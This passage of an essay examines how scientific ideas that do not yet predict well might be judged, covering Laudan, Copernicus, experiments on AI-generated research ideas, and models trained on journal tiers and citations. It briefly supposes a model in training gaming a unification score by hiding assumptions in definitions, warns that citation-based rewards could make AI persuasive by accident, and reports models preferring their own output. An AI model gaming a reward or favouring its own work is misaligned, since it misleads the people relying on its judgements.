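Some of what Tao said about the abilities of AI is now out of date. In March, he had not yet seen AI tools get past the point where standard techniques fail on a hard problem, and he thought one-shot attempts were the wrong approach to problems like the Riemann hypothesis. By Torres's account, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Tao's view of the Riemann hypothesis itself has held up better. He could imagine "smart humans assisted by extremely powerful AI tools" solving it, and Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months, repeatedly guiding the model with his own expertise.

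Tao's remark about Copernicus was about choosing between rival theories while the evidence is incomplete, whereas a finished proof has no rival. The new results do undermine any broad claim that AI needs slow human judgement to make major discoveries, but Tao had doubted reinforcement learning only for achievements whose value depends on their context, not for more localised problems.

Some evidence supports that doubt. People could certify the Riemann proof in a day, but they cannot yet tell which of its 17 million lines contain something worth learning. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated? (2026)* faces the same difficulty in measuring AI's effect on mathematics. In some areas the number of new preprints has doubled in less than a year, but the value of the additional work is hard to quantify, so the paper uses a crude substitute and counts solutions to problems on well-known lists of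 open problems.

Counting solutions works because mathematicians have already decided which problems matter. The Riemann hypothesis became famous because people found, over 167 years, that other results depended on it, and djbinder's ranking by mentions in papers adds up many smaller judgements of the same sort. Mathematicians had therefore applied Tao's test of time to the questions before any AI system attempted them, but the ranking cannot assess a question that nobody has asked yet, because no papers mention it.

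## How to judge an idea that does not yet predict better

Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 theories about a question that no proof checker can settle. Suppose also that 2 are right, but one of them predicts worse than the accepted theory at first. A short-term predictive check passes the other right theory and 5 per cent of the wrong ones.

The check cuts the list from 998 wrong theories and 2 right ones to about 50 wrong and 1 right. If an expert needs a month to examine each theory properly, working through the list takes a little over four years with the check and eighty-three years without it.

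Early failure therefore still counts against an idea, though fairly weakly. Each theory starts with a 1 in 500 chance of being right. Passing the check raises this about tenfold, to about 1 in 51, while failing only roughly halves it, to 1 in 949.

The judge could do better by applying a second check to the 949 theories that failed. If this check passed the late starter and only 5 per cent of the wrong theories, it would add 1 right theory and about 47 wrong ones to the list. The expert would then find both right theories within about eight years. But the second check would have to use something other than the predictions on which the late starter had already failed, and still reject nearly all the wrong theories. Nobody knows how many wrong theories most of the proposed checks would let through.

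### Working on a theory without believing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. People accept a theory when they treat it as true, for instance by relying on its calculations to build a bridge. They pursue it when they develop it because it might turn out well. Laudan thought scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but that they could reasonably pursue one with a worse record if it is solving problems faster.

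Whether a theory is worth pursuing also depends on how much it would be worth if it were right. Suppose a right theory is worth 2,000 months of an expert's time. A theory that has failed the check has a 1 in 949 chance of being right, so a month spent examining it has an expected return of about 2.1 months. The expert should spend the month, even though the theory is almost certainly wrong. If a right theory were worth only 500 months, the expected return with the same probability would be about half a month, and the expert should leave it alone.

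Sixteenth-century astronomers often pursued Copernicus's theory in this way. Reinhold spent years computing the Prutenic tables from *De revolutionibus* without endorsing its claim that the Earth moves, and Tycho used Copernicus's numbers in his teaching but kept the Earth at rest.

Laudan's own rule for pursuit would have helped the Copernican system less. Like Lakatos's method, it can only be applied to a theory with a track record, and Kepler had to start work before the system had much of one.

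A developer can also apply Laudan's distinction to training. It makes sense to keep a theory that has failed a predictive check away from a doctor or engineer who would rely on it, but that doesn't justify using the same score as a training reward, which would make similar proposals rarer. The failed theories could go into an archive instead. If each one is a working program, a computer can rescore all 949 whenever new data arrive, with almost no effort. Rescoring would recover a theory that failed because of bad measurements, but it would not have turned Copernicus's circles into ellipses, because that change required somebody to rewrite the theory.

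### Testing where the rivals disagree

A judge can learn much more from data on which rival theories disagree than from whatever data are available, which is what an ordinary predictive check uses. The statisticians William Hunter and Albey Reiner turned this into a procedure in 1965. The experimenter fits both models to the existing data, runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most, and repeats the process.

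The choice of observation makes a large difference even for the longitude of Mars. A judge would need more than 600 observations of that longitude as seen from the Sun to tell Ptolemy's model from Copernicus's, but only about seven as seen from the Earth, if astronomers made those seven when the models differ most.

An AI system could look for such disagreements for every theory it proposes. Given the two planetary systems as programs, it could calculate the distance, size, brightness and phase of every planet under each, and list the largest disagreements. Such a list would have given a judge in 1543 a prediction that Copernicus never made, that Venus can appear full, to be tested once a suitable instrument existed.

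The wait would have lasted sixty-seven years, and no amount of computing could have replaced the telescope. The method also tests only the rivals that somebody has thought of, and in 1543 nobody had thought of Tycho's system, which predicts the same phases as Copernicus's. Nor can the method distinguish two theories that agree about everything observable, as Lorentz's and Einstein's do.

### Credit for explaining more with less

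A judge can also credit a theory when one assumption explains several facts that its rivals have to assume separately. Copernicus's theory did well by this standard in 1543, although it predicted planetary longitudes no better than Ptolemy's, so the standard is a natural candidate for the second check.

Checking for unification is harder to automate than it looks. Somebody has to supply the probabilities that Myrvold's measure requires, which are those of one fact given another under each theory. A language model could estimate them, but for historical cases its estimates would reflect what it has read about who turned out to be right. For new theories, a system in training could raise its score by hiding assumptions inside definitions, since a single symbol can stand for a whole table of data. Kepler's nested solids would also have scored well, although they were wrong. Nobody has measured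 what share of wrong theories a check for unification lets through, and the 5 per cent used for the second check in the illustration above was an assumption.

### How well experts judge untested ideas

Research groups and funders mostly rely on experts' judgement to decide which untested ideas to pursue. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how well such judgements held up after researchers carried out the ideas. They took 43 proposals for research on language models that reviewers had already scored, 19 by human experts and 24 by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned each proposal to a researcher with experience of its topic, who spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out and wrote a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing which ideas came from AI.

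The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On every measure, the AI ideas scored better than the other group before the projects were carried out and worse afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant.

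The reviewers' first scores also did little to predict which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, but a sample of 24 is too small to show that exciting ideas do worse, since the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.6 and 0.1.

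The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Another impressed reviewers with its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, but the researcher replaced them with an automatic judge to save time and money. Six AI proposals lost a planned human evaluation in this way, although excluding those proposals did not change the main results.

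These ideas did the opposite of what Tao described, looking good at first and worse after somebody tried them. The study provides little evidence about ideas that take a long time to prove their worth, because the second round of scores was itself a fairly quick check, and an idea that needed ten years would have done badly in it. All the proposals also concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI system's underlying model dates from 2024. The study does show that a few weeks of work on an idea can overturn experts' first opinion of it. That is a good reason to try ideas out before rejecting or praising them, where doing so is practical.

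### Judges trained on what journals published

Patel doubted that developers could train AI on judgement that scientists cannot put into words, but they may not need the words, since a model can learn from examples of past decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tried this in eight fields. They reduced published articles to short pitches that gave the research question and its theoretical framing but left out the methods, results and journal name. They then trained language models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each article.

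The best model for each field was right between 55 per cent of the time, in public administration, and 85.5 per cent, in psychology. Guessing would give 25 per cent. In management, Gong and colleagues could also compare the models with people:

| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading AI models without this training | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of 174 junior researchers | 40.8% |
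| Majority vote of 48 journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best specially trained model | 59.2% |

The human majority votes leave out tied pitches. The editors also agreed on tiers only about as often as they would have by chance, although they agreed somewhat better on which pitches were stronger. The untrained AI models tended to be too generous, and six of the eleven never used the lowest tier. According to earlier research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), reviews by language models also focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

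Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which expects that identifying promising questions will still require human expertise. The results in management make this less certain, but the trained models had an advantage in that contest. They were trained on about 4,500 pitches labelled with the tier of the journal, while the editors had only their general experience, and each pitch was rated by about three editors on average. The task was also to predict where an article had appeared, which differs from judging whether its idea was good.

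Training on examples worked better than training on reasoning. When Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for reasoning its way to the correct tier, it reached only 40.3 per cent. This supports Patel's view that scientists' judgement is hard to put into words, but developers can still train a model on that judgement, at least where an institution has left thousands of examples. However, the model learns the institution's habits, including its mistakes. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant paradigms. Such a bias would have counted against a Copernican theory in 1543, which was neither incremental nor part of the dominant paradigm.

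### Traces of fruitfulness in citations

Tao suggested to Patel that fruitful ideas might leave traces in data, such as citations or mentions at conferences, and that sociologists of science could learn to detect them. He thought astronomers might be good at this because they are used to drawing conclusions from faint signals. As an example of this kind of inference, he described a study that used misprints in citations. If many papers repeat the same wrong page number, researchers probably copied the reference without reading the original.

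The example is also a warning about citations. In 2003, Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of the people who cite a paper have read it. Some papers therefore collect citations because they already have them.

Several groups have nevertheless trained models on citation counts. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had received far more citations than the other. They then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a model to pick the more cited paper. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and received a reward of 1 if it picked correctly.

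The main model, with 30 billion parameters, improved its accuracy on new pairs of papers from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The model did about as well on papers from 2025, which were not in its training data. It also improved on pairs matched by author and institution, so recognising famous universities does not explain all of the improvement.

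Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model generated several ideas in response to a paper, the judge compared them in pairs, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models picked the trained model's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. But the figure was 73 per cent when the judge used to train the model had no citation training, so the citations added only eight or nine points. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Si's experiment gives good reason not to trust these ratings on their own.

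A reward based on predicted citations also favours persuasive writing, because the judge is given only a title and an abstract. Tao told Patel that persuading other scientists is a real part of science, and gave the example of Darwin, who had to make his case while pieces of his theory were missing. He added that it may be a good thing that developers have not yet optimised AI to be persuasive. They could do so by accident if they train it with a citation judge.

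### The limit on how far ahead a judge can learn to see

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can be expected to receive over unlimited time. By that definition, a paper that is cited mostly late can have more impact than one that is cited early. But they could train their model only on citations that papers had already received, and they acknowledge that their method may miss work that becomes influential late.

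A system that predicts citations over five years shows the limit especially clearly. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, collected almost 3 million papers and trained a network to predict each one's later citations from its title, abstract and date. They also predicted its PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers. For papers from early 2021, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.62 for citations and 0.47 for PageRank.

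To test the network fairly on 2021, Li and Jacobson had to train it only on information available by then. A paper from 2019 had only one or two years of citations, so only papers published between 2013 and 2015 gave the network full five-year records to learn from. Predicting further ahead requires training on older papers. Kepler published his elliptical orbits sixty-six years after *De revolutionibus*. A judge trained today to recognise ideas that take sixty-six years to prove their worth could learn only from papers published by 1960, when many of today's fields did not exist.

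A high average score can also hide failures on the papers that matter most. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) notes that citation counts are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few papers receive very many citations and most receive few. A judge can get 83 per cent of ordinary pairs right and still miss most of the rare papers that change a field. Running more comparisons does not help if the judge undervalues an idea because it contradicts everything in its field, since the judge will make the same mistake in every pair.

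### Would citation-trained taste have favoured Copernicus?

A count of the attention *De revolutionibus* received in its first five years would have ended in 1548, three years before Reinhold published the Prutenic tables and gave most astronomers a practical reason to use Copernicus's work. Printers issued only three editions of the book in its first seventy-five years, in 1543, 1566 and 1617. Over roughly the same period they issued far more editions of Sacrobosco's *Sphere*, a thirteenth-century introduction to Earth-centred astronomy. A judge trained on short-term attention would probably have preferred another textbook like the *Sphere* to *De revolutionibus*.

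Judged over fifty years or more, Copernicus's book would have done well. Gingerich tracked down about 600 surviving copies of the first two editions and found that many owners had studied them closely. But their notes show more interest in the technical astronomy than in the arrangement of the universe. Reinhold, for example, filled the technical chapters of his copy with annotations and wrote few in the chapters on that arrangement. On the title page he wrote, as an axiom of astronomy, that heavenly motion is uniform and circular or composed of uniform and circular parts. He admired Copernicus for getting rid of the equant. The historian Robert Westman found only ten people who, between 1543 and 1600, accepted that the Earth really moves.

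A citation from Reinhold counts the same as one from Kepler. A model trained on such citations would have learned that astronomers respond to better tables and uniform motion, and it would have rewarded proposals that offered more of either. It would probably have rated *De revolutionibus* highly but its central idea poorly, and perhaps given a higher rating to a version with Copernicus's numbers and the Earth at rest. Tycho later proposed such a version, which kept the common orbit that tied the planets together. So the model might have preserved much of what was good in the theory, for partly mistaken reasons.

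This assumes that the judge could learn from sixteenth-century reactions to Copernicus. A judge trained before 1543 would have seen almost no successful astronomy in which the Earth moved. Accuracy falls noticeably even when standards change much less than accepting Copernicus would have required. When Gong and colleagues trained a management model on articles from 2015 to 2020 instead of more recent ones, its accuracy on articles from after mid-2025 fell from 58.3 to 46.7 per cent. They attribute the drop mainly to journals becoming more selective.

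### Keeping several research programmes alive

If no judge can reliably tell which ideas will eventually predict better, a scientific community can avoid depending on one judge. Patel and Nielsen both favour keeping many research programmes going at once. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a mathematical argument for this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990).

Suppose that ten teams can work on programme A, which everyone agrees has a 70 per cent chance of being right, or on programme B, which has 30 per cent. Each team on the right programme has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. If n teams work on A, the probability that somebody succeeds is

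P(n) = 0.7(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + 0.3(1 − 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰).

The community's chance of success is just under 70 per cent if all ten teams work on A, and 97 per cent if six work on A and four on B. It should therefore put four teams on B, even though all ten consider B probably wrong. This applies Laudan's distinction to a group.

Scientists who want credit may spread out in this way without being told to. If all ten teams work on A and are equally likely to win a single prize, each has about a 7 per cent chance of winning it. A team that moves alone to B has a 15 per cent chance. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science's custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps to divide labour efficiently. AI agents need no such incentive, since a developer can assign four of them to B.

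Sharing results too quickly can undo the benefit. Suppose a new treatment works for 60 per cent of patients and the old one for 50 per cent, and researchers give up on the new one if it helps fewer than half of the patients whose results they see. In a trial of ten patients, there is a 17 per cent chance of that happening. If three groups each run such a trial and pool their results, the chance that they all give up is about 10 per cent. If each group sees only its own results, the chance is about half of 1 per cent.

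Kevin Zollman found this effect in computer simulations of scientific communities. His 2010 paper used the example of the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most researchers dropped after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria. The theory recovered only in the 1980s. In his simulations, groups more often reached the right answer if members heard from only some of their colleagues or started with stubborn opinions. Groups with both features stayed divided for too long. This gives some support to Patel's wish for AI scientists with idiosyncratic biases. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that limiting communication helps only when a problem is hard, for instance because the options differ little and evidence is scarce. The choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus was hard in much this way.

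The main drawback is that somebody must keep funding programmes that are mostly wrong. A community can support ten of them, but not all 949 theories that failed the check, so it still needs some of the methods above to choose which to continue.

### When the scientists are copies of one model

Kitcher's calculation also assumes that the teams fail independently. If all the agents on a programme were copies that think exactly alike, they would succeed or fail together. With six on A and four on B, the chance of success would then fall from 97 to 50 per cent, the same as with one agent on each.

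Real copies give varied answers, but fewer distinct ones than their number suggests. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), from the Stanford group that ran the experiment on carrying out ideas, had a model generate 4,000 ideas for a topic and found only about 200 distinct ones. Newer models may be more varied, but they still show signs of the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

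These models are improving quickly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the leading models averaged 65 per cent on such tasks, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. But Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and a higher average score would not necessarily fix that. A model that judges its own ideas against another system's may therefore remove the variety that the developer was trying to keep. In one test by Tong and colleagues, three language models judged contests in which they also competed. The team's trained model still won slightly more than half of these contests, so any such bias was not decisive there.

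Using models from different developers may help little if they have learned from the same examples. Gong and colleagues built their judges for management research on different models, but the judges agreed with each other far more than the editors agreed among themselves. Averaging two of the judges raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, and averaging did not help in most other fields.

People and models made more varied mistakes. On the 89 management pitches where the editors' vote produced a clear winner, the editors, the pair of models or both chose the correct tier 77.5 per cent of the time. That is the highest accuracy anyone could reach on those pitches by combining their answers, and reaching it would require knowing which to believe whenever they disagreed.
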